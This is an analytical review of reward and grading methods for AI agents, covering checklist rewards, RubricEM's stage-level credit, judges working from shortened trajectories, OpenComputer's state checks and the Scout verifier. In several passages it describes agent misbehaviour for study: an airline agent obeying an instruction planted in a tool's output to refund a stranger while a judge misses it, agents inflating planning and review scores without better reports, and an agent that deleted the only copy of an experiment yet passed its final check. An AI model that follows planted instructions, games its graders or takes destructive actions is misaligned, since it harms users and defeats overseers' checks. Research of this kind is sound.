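A more basic objection to any checklist taken from one successful conversation is that the agent may find another good way to do the task. Suppose it cancels the Friday booking and makes a new one for Saturday at the same total price. The customer is just as well off, but the agent fails item C because that item requires the change-booking tool. Item C is also strict, so the rollout ends and the agent can't earn any reward in later turns.

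*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this problem. It includes a correct route for every task but never uses it to decide whether an agent passes. It's a little odd that the company then graded the tool calls as well as the answer in its own training experiment.

CM2's instructions to GPT-5 also address the objection. They require a checklist to allow different procedures that produce the same verifiable result, and to leave out the original agent's failed attempts. The agent can satisfy an item at any step. But the instructions also include an example checklist whose first item is strict and requires the agent to have called "the required tool" with the correct parameter. A language model that writes thousands of checklists from this example will probably name specific tools in many of them.

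Other parts of CM2 favour the original route too. Each item comes with a snippet of the original conversation, which may make the judge less likely to accept a different route. The simulator returns a recorded response only for an identical call, so an agent that takes another route has to work with invented data. The dependency rule can also penalize an agent for saving time. The customer has already named the two cities, so an agent could fetch the booking and search for flights in the same step. Read literally, the formula then gives no credit for item B, because item A wasn't satisfied before that step, and the agent loses 0.2.

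Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often their checklists reject a valid alternative, but the benchmark results suggest that the damage is limited. On τ²-Bench, which checks whether the database ends up in the right state however the agent got there, CM2 did much better than a model trained only to imitate the original conversations. A direct test would collect attempts that use different tools, confirm by hand that they worked, and count how many the checklists reject.

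The strongest-looking evidence for the objection comes from *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that need up to six linked tool calls and compared several rewards. One measured how closely the agent's calls matched a reference route. Their own reward, TIER, uses no reference route. It checks that the calls have a valid format, fit the tools' specifications and run without errors, and that the final answer is correct. The table shows accuracy by the number of calls a task requires.

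| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer only | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match with a reference route | 90.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without the check for errors | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that matching fails on long tasks because it penalizes valid alternatives. The third row makes that doubtful, because its reward has no reference route and so can't penalize alternatives, yet its results are almost the same as those for matching. Neither reward checks that the calls run, which may explain more than the reference route does. Matching is also much stricter than a checklist, and the researchers used their own benchmark. The first row is still evidence against avoiding the problem by grading only the final answer.

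There is also a case for rewarding agents that use the usual tools. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) defines a task's standard tools as those used in more than half of successful runs, and treats straying from them as a cause of failure. A checklist based on many successful runs would keep the tools that most of them needed and drop one agent's habits. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) partly does this by collecting several trajectories from strong models and extracting subgoals that an agent can reach in more than one way. It also lists forbidden actions for each task, such as rebooting the system.

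*DRACO* (2026) has a model write new criteria from the policy's own rollouts and instructs it to focus on what each rollout got wrong. The criteria then don't depend on someone else's route, but the model must recognise errors without a successful example to compare against. The instruction lists "an unnecessary detour" as one kind of shortfall, and the model could easily mistake an unfamiliar route for one.

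If there is a working database, a program can check its end state. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines this check with a score for matching the reference calls, because neither alone is enough to show that an agent used its tools correctly. For example, looking up a booking leaves the database unchanged, so checking the end state can't show whether the agent looked up the booking before answering.

The airline experiment by Modecrua and colleagues suggests where a checklist should be specific. Calls that exactly matched a reference action were far more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, but lookups were equally common in both. In the Lisbon example, item C should therefore require the right passenger and a Saturday morning flight, whichever tools the agent uses. Items A and B could be combined into a single check that the agent knew the booking and the available flights before it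 changed anything.

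## RubricEM: grading the stages of a research project

A single report score can't show whether the planning, searching or writing was at fault, and GRPO gives all three the same advantage. CM2's checklists can locate a fault in a single turn, but training collapsed when each turn or step had its own advantage. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides a research trajectory more coarsely, into four stages, and gives each stage its own score and advantage.

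### Planning, research, review and writing

In the planning stage, the agent works out what the user needs, writes a rubric for itself and drafts a search plan. The rubric lists the facts the report needs, the connections it should draw and the mistakes it should avoid. For the desalination question, an agent might list the energy use of each water source, require a comparison for a dry coastal city, and rule out treating a plant operator's figures as independent evidence.

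After each search in the research stage, the agent compares its evidence with this rubric and decides whether to continue. It can rewrite the plan and the rubric if the results contradict its assumptions. In the review stage, it matches the evidence to each rubric item and outlines the report. It then writes the report with citations.

Li and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B this routine through SFT on about 10,700 trajectories from Gemini-3.1-Pro, a large Google model. They discarded many others because Gemini often didn't follow the rules, for example by answering without searching.

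Some of RubricEM's benefit comes from organising the work into stages, even when the stages aren't graded. A model fine-tuned on staged trajectories did better than one fine-tuned on unstaged trajectories from the same teacher. It also gained more from reinforcement learning that graded only the report.

### Scoring a stage

The judge is Gemini-3-Flash, a cheaper Google model. It reads all eight rollouts for a question together and writes criteria for each stage that separate the better rollouts from the worse ones. One criterion for the research stage might be whether the agent changed its queries when two sources disagreed. The judge then reads each rollout separately and marks it 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The stage score is the weighted average of these marks, scaled to between 0 and 1, with the marks reversed for criteria that describe a fault. The writing stage also keeps the fixed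 criteria from DR Tulu's training data.

The judge may take ideas from the agents' planning rubrics, since one rubric might include a requirement that the others lack. But it never grades a rollout against that rollout's own rubric, because the agent could then raise its score by writing an easier one.

The judge has access to the finished report when it scores the earlier stages, so a good report might make the planning look better than it was. Li and colleagues tested this by rescoring 265 trajectories with the report hidden, and 89.9% of the 2,045 verdicts on earlier stages stayed the same. The judge evidently isn't just scoring the plan by the quality of the report. Its verdicts could still be wrong, though, because a judge that overrates long plans would do so whether or not the report was hidden.

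### From stage scores to advantages

A good plan should get some credit for the research and writing it makes possible. RubricEM therefore gives each stage a return, which is its own score plus a weighted share of the later ones:

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{kj} R_j$$

Here $R_k$ is the score of stage $k$, and $\lambda_{kj}$ is the weight that stage $k$ gives to a later stage $j$. Li and colleagues set the weights by hand:

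| Return for | Planning score | Research score | Review score | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Research | – | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Review | – | – | 1 | 0.8 |
| Writing | – | – | – | 1 |

For each stage, the program subtracts the group's mean return and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole rollouts. Everything the agent wrote in that stage gets the resulting advantage.

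Take a group of just two rollouts, A and B, whose reports both score 0.6 (the numbers are invented):

| | Planning | Research | Review | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score, B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return, A | 1.84 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Return, B | 1.60 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Advantage, A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A's planning return, for example, is 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.84. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this pair, because the report scores are equal, which makes both advantages 0. RubricEM makes A's planning and B's research more likely, and A's research and B's planning less likely.

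Later scores can also outweigh the judge's score for a plan. If B's plan had scored 0.8, its return would have been 1.90, and the update would have reinforced it over A's plan, which scored higher. That makes sense if B's plan led to better research, but B may have had better luck with its search results.

Li and colleagues also prove that, before this normalisation, stage scores can bring the update closer to an ideal one than the report score alone. For stage $k$ the condition is

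$$\sum_{j\ge k} \lambda_{kj}\,\epsilon_{kj} < M_k - \epsilon_{kK}$$

where $\epsilon_{kj}$ limits how far the judge's errors on stage $j$ can distort the update, $K$ is the writing stage, and $M_k$ is how much the update would miss by using even a perfect report score alone. In other words, the judge's errors must be small compared with what the report score leaves out. Li and colleagues don't measure either quantity. Their ideal update is also defined as the one based on the true scores of all the stages, so the proof assumes that the stages matter in themselves. It gives no reason to grade them to someone who cares only about the report.

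### Lessons from earlier attempts

RubricEM also trains the agent to write down what it can learn from a finished attempt. For each question, the program picks one of the eight rollouts at random, and the same model writes eight alternative reflections on it. Each reflection contains criteria for the next attempt and up to four general lessons. One lesson from the desalination question might be to take both energy figures from the same period before comparing them.

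The model writes its reflections without access to the scores. The judge, which has the scores, rates each reflection on whether it diagnoses the attempt correctly (40% of the rating), gives specific advice (30%) and would help with other questions (30%). GRPO then uses all eight ratings to update the model, so learning to write reflections also changes the model that does the research. The best reflection is stored in a bank.

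When the agent gets a new question during training, its prompt includes the reflections on the two most similar earlier questions. Three steps later it gets the question again, this time with the reflection on its first attempt.

The ratings are only the judge's prediction of what will help. Since the agent soon attempts the same question again, Li and colleagues could have rewarded each reflection based on whether the next report improved. That reward would have been noisier, because search results vary, but it would have measured usefulness directly.

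### Cost and results

The main run took 10,368 H100 GPU-hours over 20 days, including time waiting for outside services. Li and colleagues report results for the model after 1,400 steps, shortly before repeated machine failures ended the run. DR Tulu took about 9,700 GPU-hours to reach 1,900 steps.

The four benchmarks include ResearchRubrics, which has 101 research tasks with criteria written by experts.

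| Model | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with RubricEM's search | 24.5 | 58.4 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 33.9 |
| RubricEM after SFT | 39.0 | 71.8 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 49.2 |
| RubricEM after 1,400 steps | 49.3 | 74.5 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 55.5 |
| DR Tulu after SFT | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| DR Tulu after 1,900 steps | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 46.4 | 53.6 |
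| OpenAI Deep Research | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 59.7 | 59.9 |

The comparison with DR Tulu uses the same benchmarks and grading methods, but RubricEM's 1.9-point lead is over DR Tulu's 1,900-step checkpoint, not its final version. The lead is also little evidence of whether stage-level credit helps, because RubricEM was already 3.2 points ahead after SFT and gained less from reinforcement learning (6.3 points against 7.6), though in fewer steps.

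The search tools also differ: RubricEM's web search returns summaries written by a Gemini model, while DR Tulu's returns plain snippets. On the three benchmarks both groups used, untrained Qwen3-8B averages 37.0 with RubricEM's search and 23.5 in Shao and colleagues' tests. Different prompts may explain part of that gap, but it is far larger than the gap between the trained agents. On the same benchmarks, the final DR Tulu averages 58.0 after 4,000 steps, and RubricEM averages 57.2.

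RubricEM's average of 55.5 isn't comparable with averages from other papers. DeepRubric's 68.3 includes SQAv2, which Li and colleagues left out because it emphasises precise academic citation. They also used no citation reward, so RubricEM's citations remain largely untested. *Dr.Credit* reports an average of 61.7, but it replaces HealthBench with questions from DeepRubric's collection. On the three benchmarks the two papers share, its agent scores higher than RubricEM on ResearchQA (79.8 against 74.5), lower on DeepResearch Bench (46.1 against 47.8) and level on ResearchRubrics.

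### What the ablations isolate

For a fairer test, Li and colleagues trained four versions from the same SFT model for 600 steps each, with the same search tools and judge. For one version, they graded only the report, using criteria that changed during training, as in DR Tulu. For the others, they added stage-level credit, reflections, or both. They tested all four on the same 100 questions from each benchmark, without giving the agents any reflections to read.

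Stage-level credit and reflections each raised the average above report-only grading, and the version with both did best. Li and colleagues plotted these results as curves without giving exact figures and ran each version once, so it's hard to say how large or reliable the gains are.

The stage-level version also makes two changes at once. It grades more of the agent's work and assigns each score to a particular part of the trajectory. Testing a version that combines all the stage scores into one reward for the whole rollout would show which change matters. CM2's most stable version worked that way.

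The reflection version has a similar problem because it gets extra training updates from the reflections and its rollouts include hints from earlier attempts. In a separate test of these 600-step models on DeepResearch Bench, the version with both additions wrote better reports when it could read reflections, but the report-only version didn't. This suggests the training taught the agent to use reflections as well as write them.

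### Grading the report or the work behind it

The main argument for grading only the report is that it's what the reader gets. Someone with an accurate, well-sourced report on desalination has no reason to care whether the agent planned it carefully.

Grading only the report also leaves the agent free to choose its method. RubricEM's agent must plan before its first search and review its evidence before writing. The format doesn't allow it to draft a report early and then search for whatever the draft lacks, as many people do.

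The cost of grading depends on how many calls the judge makes and how much it reads in each. Li and colleagues estimate that their judge cost 60–70% less than DR Tulu's, even though it reads more than the report, because it marks all of a rollout's criteria in one call, whereas DR Tulu's judge rereads the report for every criterion. Grading only the report in a single call would cost even less.

The case for grading stages is that a report score can hide how the report was produced. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that scoring only the result can create an "Illusion of Competence" by overlooking a flawed process. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the developer MiroMind, graded the research process of 13 systems and found weaknesses that their report scores had missed, including shallow analysis and reports that couldn't be traced back to the research. Process scores also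 predicted the systems' overall results. But better systems tend to do well on both, so this doesn't show that training an agent to research more carefully would improve its reports.

Stages are easiest to grade when progress can be measured objectively. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses an automatic verifier instead of a judge to evaluate agents' AI research after each round, but no such verifier exists for a half-finished research report.

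*Dr.Credit* comes closer to one by grading the evidence an agent finds. Each time the agent opens a web page, a judge checks whether the page adds support for any criterion in the report's rubric beyond what earlier pages provided. For each criterion, the page earns 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial support and 0.5 for valuable evidence. A search earns credit for leading to useful pages, and a smaller amount for useful snippets from pages the agent didn't open. Training then adds an advantage based on these credits to the usual report-based advantage.

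This raised the average on four benchmarks to 61.7, from 58.2 with report-only GRPO on the same data. The next table shows the results on three of the benchmarks when one part was missing. Training always used the report score for the text of the final report.

| What the research turns learned from | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Report score and new evidence | – |
| New evidence only | −2.3 |
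| Report score only | −3.5 |
| Report score and evidence, with repeats counted as new | −3.0 |

Training also took 15% less time than report-only GRPO, even with the extra judging, partly because the agent learned to finish in fewer turns.

Both sets of ablations therefore favour grading the research steps as well as the report. The support is moderate. Two groups using different methods found gains over matched baselines, but only *Dr.Credit* gives exact figures, and CM2's collapses show that finer-grained credit can also make training fail. The results don't support dropping the report score, since *Dr.Credit*'s agent did worse when its research turns were rewarded for evidence alone.

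### Stages that only look diligent

An agent can also learn to plan and review in ways that raise the judge's scores without improving the report. RubricEM's weights allow this. Suppose one rollout scores 0.9 for planning, research and review but only 0.4 for its report, while another scores 0.6 for the three earlier stages and 0.8 for its report. The first rollout has higher returns for both planning (2.12 versus 1.84) and research (1.58 versus 1.48), so the update would reinforce its planning and research even though its report scored half as much.

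CaRR avoids this by giving credit for evidence only when the final answer is correct. RubricEM doesn't have this condition, but its instructions forbid the judge from writing criteria that reward the agent for merely including a section, following a weak plan or doing unnecessary work. Li and colleagues don't report whether the trained agent found ways around those instructions.

*Dr.Credit* gives no credit for a page that repeats known evidence, so the agent gains less from activity that only looks productive. This rule accounts for most of the benefit of evidence credit, which improved on report-only training by only half a point when repeats counted as new.

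One way to look for empty diligence is to check whether process scores predict anything you can't predict from the result. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, did this for coding agents that write tests to detect a known bug. They first predicted which of 1,255 attempts would pass a hidden check from only the visible result and the cost of each attempt, then added a judge's score for the agent's process.

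Scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters didn't clearly improve the predictions. A judge with 32 billion added five percentage points to the chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one. But it added only two points when the predictions already used simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test.

Yan and colleagues' method would suit RubricEM, although they studied evaluation rather than training, and a judge may learn more from a research plan than from a coding log. Experts could rate a sample of finished reports without seeing how the agent produced them. Li and colleagues could then check whether the stage scores predict those ratings better than the judge's report score alone.

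## Verification transport and OpenComputer: what the grader gets to see

RubricEM's judge reads eight whole rollouts before it writes its criteria, but many judges read far less. A long trajectory may not fit in a judge's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the trajectories do fit, judging eight rollouts on seven criteria separately takes 56 readings per question. Some trajectories are also shortened before they reach the judge, because the agent summarised its history to save space or handed part of the work to another agent.

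### Five ways to shorten the evidence

Suppose the desalination agent opens a long government report (an invented one). The page says that reverse osmosis uses 3 kWh per cubic metre, and a note near the bottom adds that this excludes pumping the water to the city. The agent overlooks the note and presents 3 kWh as the full energy cost. Whether the judge can catch this depends on what it reads:

| What the judge reads | What happens to the note |
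|---|---|
| The final report only | The judge never sees the page, and the figure looks plausible |
| The trajectory, with long pages cut off | The cut removes the bottom of the page |
| A summary of the trajectory | The summary may keep the figure and drop the note |
| A few steps that look relevant | The judge sees the note only if it picks this page, and nothing in the agent's reasoning suggests a problem there |
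| The report, with a tool for opening pages | The judge finds the note if it decides to open the page and reads to the end |

In DR Tulu's training, the rubric judge reads only the final report, and the program truncates long web pages before the agent reads them. The agent therefore doesn't see the note either, and its report accurately reflects an incomplete page.

DR Tulu's rubric writer, the model that writes new criteria during training, normally receives the full trajectories of all eight rollouts, including their search results. In one run, Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer. Eight responses at the training limit come to about 131,000 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's context was too short for the full trajectories, so they gave the rubric writer only the final answers. After 1,000 steps, the policy's average was 4.4 points above the SFT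 model's, compared with 5.7 points in the run with GPT models.

That is a small loss, but the run changed the judge, the rubric writer and the evidence together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing search results. Without them, a rubric writer can't tell that a report copied a passage word for word, or that a rollout found a useful fact and left it out.

### Hiding part of a trajectory

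Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect of missing evidence more directly. They had judges assess finished trajectories from four benchmarks, then assess the same trajectories again with a part missing. The benchmarks ask different questions:

- AgentProcessBench (250 cases) asks whether a particular step is correct.
- ATBench (758) asks whether the agent behaved safely.
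- PlanRewardBench (441) asks which of two trajectories is better.
- AgentDojo (754) asks whether the agent did what the user wanted without obeying instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output.

Each trajectory has three shortened versions. The "macro" version replaces a block of at least two tool calls and their results with a marker, as if the agent had used one larger tool. The "delegation" version replaces at least one call and its result with a marker, as if another agent had done that part. The "compaction" version removes earlier history but keeps recent steps, including the last tool call and its result. Shortening does not change the agent's actions, the outcome or the correct verdict.

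A verdict "transports" if the judge is right about the original trajectory and still right about the shortened version. The failure rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong or unusable. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 original trajectories right. On the shortened versions of those 80, it is right on 60, wrong on 12 and gives no usable answer on 8. The failure rate is 20/80, or 25%, because the 20 trajectories it originally misjudged don't count.

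Across seven models and four ways of judging, the failure rate was 31.0% for the macro version, 30.9% for delegation and 20.3% for compaction. The similarity between the first two makes sense because both remove a block of tool use and leave a marker. Compaction probably did less damage because it always keeps the latest evidence. But this version of compaction had no written summary, so the 20.3% is the failure rate when the earlier history is lost entirely. A real summary would keep some of that history and might add mistakes.

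Missing evidence doesn't explain all of these failures. In a smaller test with two of the models and two of the benchmarks, Sheshanarayana and Goli took the failed verdicts and tried three remedies:

| What the judge got the second time | Failed verdicts that became correct |
|---|---|
| The same shortened trajectory | 23–33% |
| The names of the missing actions and tools, without their contents | 34–54% |
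| The complete missing section | 74–83% |

The contents clearly matter, since the complete section fixed far more failures than the names did. But asking again fixed about a quarter to a third, so part of the 31% comes from instability in the judges. A control in which each judge read the original trajectory twice would show how much. The instability is least surprising on ATBench, where direct judges with the whole trajectory reached only about 55–62% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). Many of their correct verdicts must have been lucky, and those can easily change on a second reading.

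### How judges respond to the gap

The four ways of judging differ in what a judge may do when it lacks evidence. A direct judge gives a verdict anyway. An evidence-based judge first decides whether it can see enough and abstains if it can't. A look-up judge may ask for the missing section before it decides. An auditing judge reviews the evidence-based verdict without any new evidence.

The two middle columns of the next table break down the failures for the macro version. The last two columns cover all three kinds of shortening on ATBench and AgentDojo, and include only trajectories that the judge originally assessed correctly.

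| Judge | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Bad trajectories it now accepts | Good trajectories it now rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% | 6.6% |
| Evidence-based | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% | 4.7% |
| Look-up | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% | 13.1% |
| Auditing | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% | 5.4% |

All four judges became too lenient far more often than too strict, probably because the missing section often contains the bad action. Suppose an airline agent obeys a planted instruction to refund a stranger and then correctly changes the customer's booking. If the refund is in the missing section, the judge's input contains only the correct work. In training, this judge would reward the policy for the refund.

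Direct judging had the lowest overall failure rate, but mainly because it almost always produces a verdict. In a training reward, an abstention usually does less harm than a wrong verdict, because the program can fetch more evidence or leave the criterion out, whereas a wrong verdict goes into the update unnoticed. By that standard the evidence-based judge did best, with a third fewer wrong verdicts than direct judging. Auditing reduced wrong verdicts by only another 1.2 points and left many more trajectories without a verdict. When evidence was missing, the audit corrected 8.7% of the first-round judgments that needed fixing and overturned 28.5% of the correct ones.

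The look-up judge's results are disappointing, since it could have retrieved everything missing but requested the missing section only 37% of the time. This may be partly because its instructions ruled out requests made merely out of uncertainty.

The average also hides a large difference between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newest of the seven, had a lower failure rate as a look-up judge than as a direct judge on every benchmark and with every kind of shortening. On the macro version of ATBench, for example, its rate fell from 10.9% to 3.6%. But on AgentDojo, the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model from OpenAI, rose from 15.1% to 55.7%. Giving a judge a look-up tool therefore seems worthwhile if the model is good at deciding when to use it, and developers should test that before relying on the judge.

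### Screenshots against application state

For some tasks, a program can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven checks per task on average. When the agent finishes, a program reads the application's files, databases or internal data to determine which checks pass, and the reward is the fraction that do.

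To compare this with a language-model judge, Wei and colleagues had people grade completed trajectories from 120 tasks. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions and picked the steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion. It then graded each criterion from the screenshots of those steps and could request more screenshots. The program and the judge used the same criteria.

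| Agreement with people | Whole tasks | Individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with selected screenshots | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |
| Check of application state | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because every criterion has to pass, so one wrong verdict can change the result. With seven criteria and independent errors, a judge that is right on 92.2% of criteria would get all seven right on only 57% of tasks. The actual judge did better, presumably because its errors cluster in the same tasks and some don't matter when the task fails on another criterion.

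Two of the paper's examples show how the judge can lack the evidence it needs. In one, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into a single cell. This looks nearly right on a screenshot with thin grid lines, but the spreadsheet file records what each cell contains. In the other, an error message and a missing output file showed that a terminal task had failed. A screenshot shows only part of the terminal's history, and it can't show that a file doesn't exist.

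Choosing steps from the agent's own account makes this worse. An agent that believes it has filled two cells will say so in its reasoning, and nothing there will lead the judge to look more closely.

Wei and colleagues didn't give the same judge the application data, so the comparison can't separate missing evidence from poor reading of the evidence the judge had. The examples suggest that missing evidence is a large part of the problem, especially in terminal tasks.

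The state checks had to be repaired before they did this well. At first they agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, only six points more than the judge. To find bugs, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and looked for cases where the checks disagreed with a language-model evaluator, the weaker of the two graders. They traced 76 cases to faulty checks and fixed 68, which raised the agreement with people to 94.1%. In one case, a photo program stored its tags in a different database from the one the check read, so the check marked four correct results as failures.

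A bug like that might do less harm in GRPO than a judge's mistakes, which differ between rollouts. The bug may fail every rollout alike and so leave the advantages unchanged.

The choice of tasks also favours the state checks. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program could grade completely, and set aside 17 with at least one criterion it couldn't check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes.

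### Errors in a trajectory that the judge can read

A judge may miss errors even when it sees the whole trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six leading models on 1,423 agent runs in software engineering (SWE-bench), terminal use (TerminalBench) and biological data analysis (BixBench). Annotators had marked the first mistake in each faulty run.

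The models had to detect whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, locate the first one. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty runs that the model flagged. F1 combines the two. The table shows three of the six models, with an added row for a judge that flags every run.

| Judge | SWE-bench precision | SWE-bench recall | SWE-bench F1 | TerminalBench precision | TerminalBench recall | TerminalBench F1 |
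|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 78.6 | 97.8 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 80.7 | 97.0 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0 | 31.7 | 42.8 | 84.5 | 92.2 | 88.2 |
| Flagging every run | 51.0 | 100 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 100 | 85.7 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, but the last row makes the detection scores look less impressive. On SWE-bench, only GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 than flagging every run. On TerminalBench, three-quarters of the runs are faulty, so a judge can score well by flagging everything. GPT-5.5's figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the correct runs there. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 instead missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs.

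All six models did clearly better than the flag-everything baseline on BixBench, where runs average about ten steps, compared with around 30 on TerminalBench and SWE-bench. They also located mistakes better on BixBench. The best model found the exact first mistake in 63.2% of faulty runs there, compared with 32.3% on TerminalBench and 26.8% on SWE-bench. The benchmarks also differ in subject matter, so run length may not be the only cause. All six models are older than the strongest ones available by autumn 2026, which may do better.

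A judge given only the latest steps of a trajectory would often miss the original mistake and find nothing wrong at the end. In faulty TerminalBench runs, the median first mistake came at step 7, while the median run had 24 steps. About 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

### Scout, a small trained verifier

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model for this task, Scout, which has 4 billion parameters and starts from a small Qwen3 reasoning model. They first trained it with SFT on 1,904 trajectories. For each trajectory, a Gemini model that could see the human labels had explained why every step was right or wrong. This stage used a context length of 128,000 tokens, enough for long trajectories.

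GRPO came next, and its reward had to deal with the fact that most steps are correct. Say a trajectory has 18 correct steps and 2 mistakes. A verifier that calls every step correct gets all of the first kind right and none of the second, so the average of the two shares is 0.5, although it has caught nothing. Rahman and colleagues multiply the shares instead, which gives 0. For a faulty trajectory the reward is

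$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,g$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout calls correct, $R_i$ is the share of mistakes that it catches, and $g$ is 1 if it recognises that the trajectory contains a mistake. If Scout catches one of the two mistakes and wrongly flags 3 of the 18 correct steps, the reward is 0.7 × 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.59. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find the mistakes. Anyone training a rubric judge could use the same idea, because a judge that passes almost everything can also look accurate if most verdicts should be passes.

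According to Rahman and colleagues, Scout locates first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. They also used it to choose the best of several attempts at a task:

| How the final attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts by three leading agents | 67.4–81.8% | 75.6–76.8% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
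| Chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is impressive for such a small model, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash is about three of 500. Scout's training trajectories came from the same two families of benchmarks, so BixBench, which was not used in training, is a cleaner test. Scout raised success on BixBench from 50.1% to 53.2%.

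Choosing among finished attempts is also an easier use of a verifier than providing a reward, and Rahman and colleagues haven't yet trained an agent using Scout as the reward.

### What a program could check in a report

For a research report, a program can inspect records of the run instead of spreadsheet cells. These records include the search results, the pages the agent opened and the text of the report. DR Tulu and CaRR already use such records to check that cited sources exist. A program could also check whether quotations match their sources and whether the report copied long passages, which a judge that reads only the report can't do.

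A program can only partly verify a numerical claim. It can confirm that "3 kWh" appears on the cited page, but it would also accept the desalination report's claim that this is the full energy use, because matching the number doesn't check what the note at the bottom of the page excludes from it.

A judge still has to assess paraphrases, comparisons, the reliability of sources and omissions, because stored records can't settle them. The judge should see the relevant source text beside each claim and be able to abstain so that the program can fetch more. Developers therefore need to keep the full pages as well as any summaries. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's main experiment, restoring the missing section corrected 85.5% of the failed verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of the others.

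State checks can also pass work that a person would reject. Rahman and colleagues found runs that passed their final check after the agent had done something destructive and irreversible. They counted between 3 and 14 such runs, depending on which model judged them. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. To catch this, a developer would have to add a check that existing files are still there, or have a judge read the agent's steps as well.

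## ResearchRubrics and RuVerBench: how often judges err and what checking costs

Even a judge that can read all the evidence sometimes gives the wrong verdict. To measure how often this happens, researchers need clear criteria and human verdicts to compare with the judge's. Both take a lot of labour, as ResearchRubrics and RuVerBench show.

### What ResearchRubrics contains

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Scale AI released in November 2025. People wrote all 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria without drafts from a language model. For each question, one expert wrote the question and its criteria, a second worked through them with the first, and a third made the final changes. The experts had strong science or engineering backgrounds and knew the topic, but were not necessarily specialists in it.

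ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or over an hour per criterion. GPT-5 wrote CM2's checklists for about $0.10 per conversation, which helps explain why developers rarely train on human-written criteria.

The criteria fall into six kinds:

| Kind | If the user asks the agent to… | …a criterion might require that the report |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirement | Compare two products and recommend one | Compares them and makes a clear recommendation |
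| Implicit requirement | Explain a medical treatment | Also covers side effects or costs |
| Synthesis | Summarise several studies of renewable energy | Identifies trends across the studies |
| References | Summarise recent findings on language models | Cites the key papers and links claims to them |
| Communication | Write a blog post for a general audience | Is concise and avoids jargon |
| Instruction following | Leave out a certain topic | Doesn't mention it |

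Each question has 20 to 43 criteria, with weights from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something the report must do, and a weight of −4 or −5 marks a fault serious enough to ruin it. The score is the same weighted share DR Tulu uses, with half credit for criteria the report partly meets.

Gemini's agent scored highest of the leading agents of the time, at 67.7%. OpenAI's got 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without half credit, the scores drop to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Sharma and colleagues found that implicit requirements and synthesis accounted for 45–50% of the failures, partly because the benchmark has many implicit criteria.

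### Agreement between judges and people

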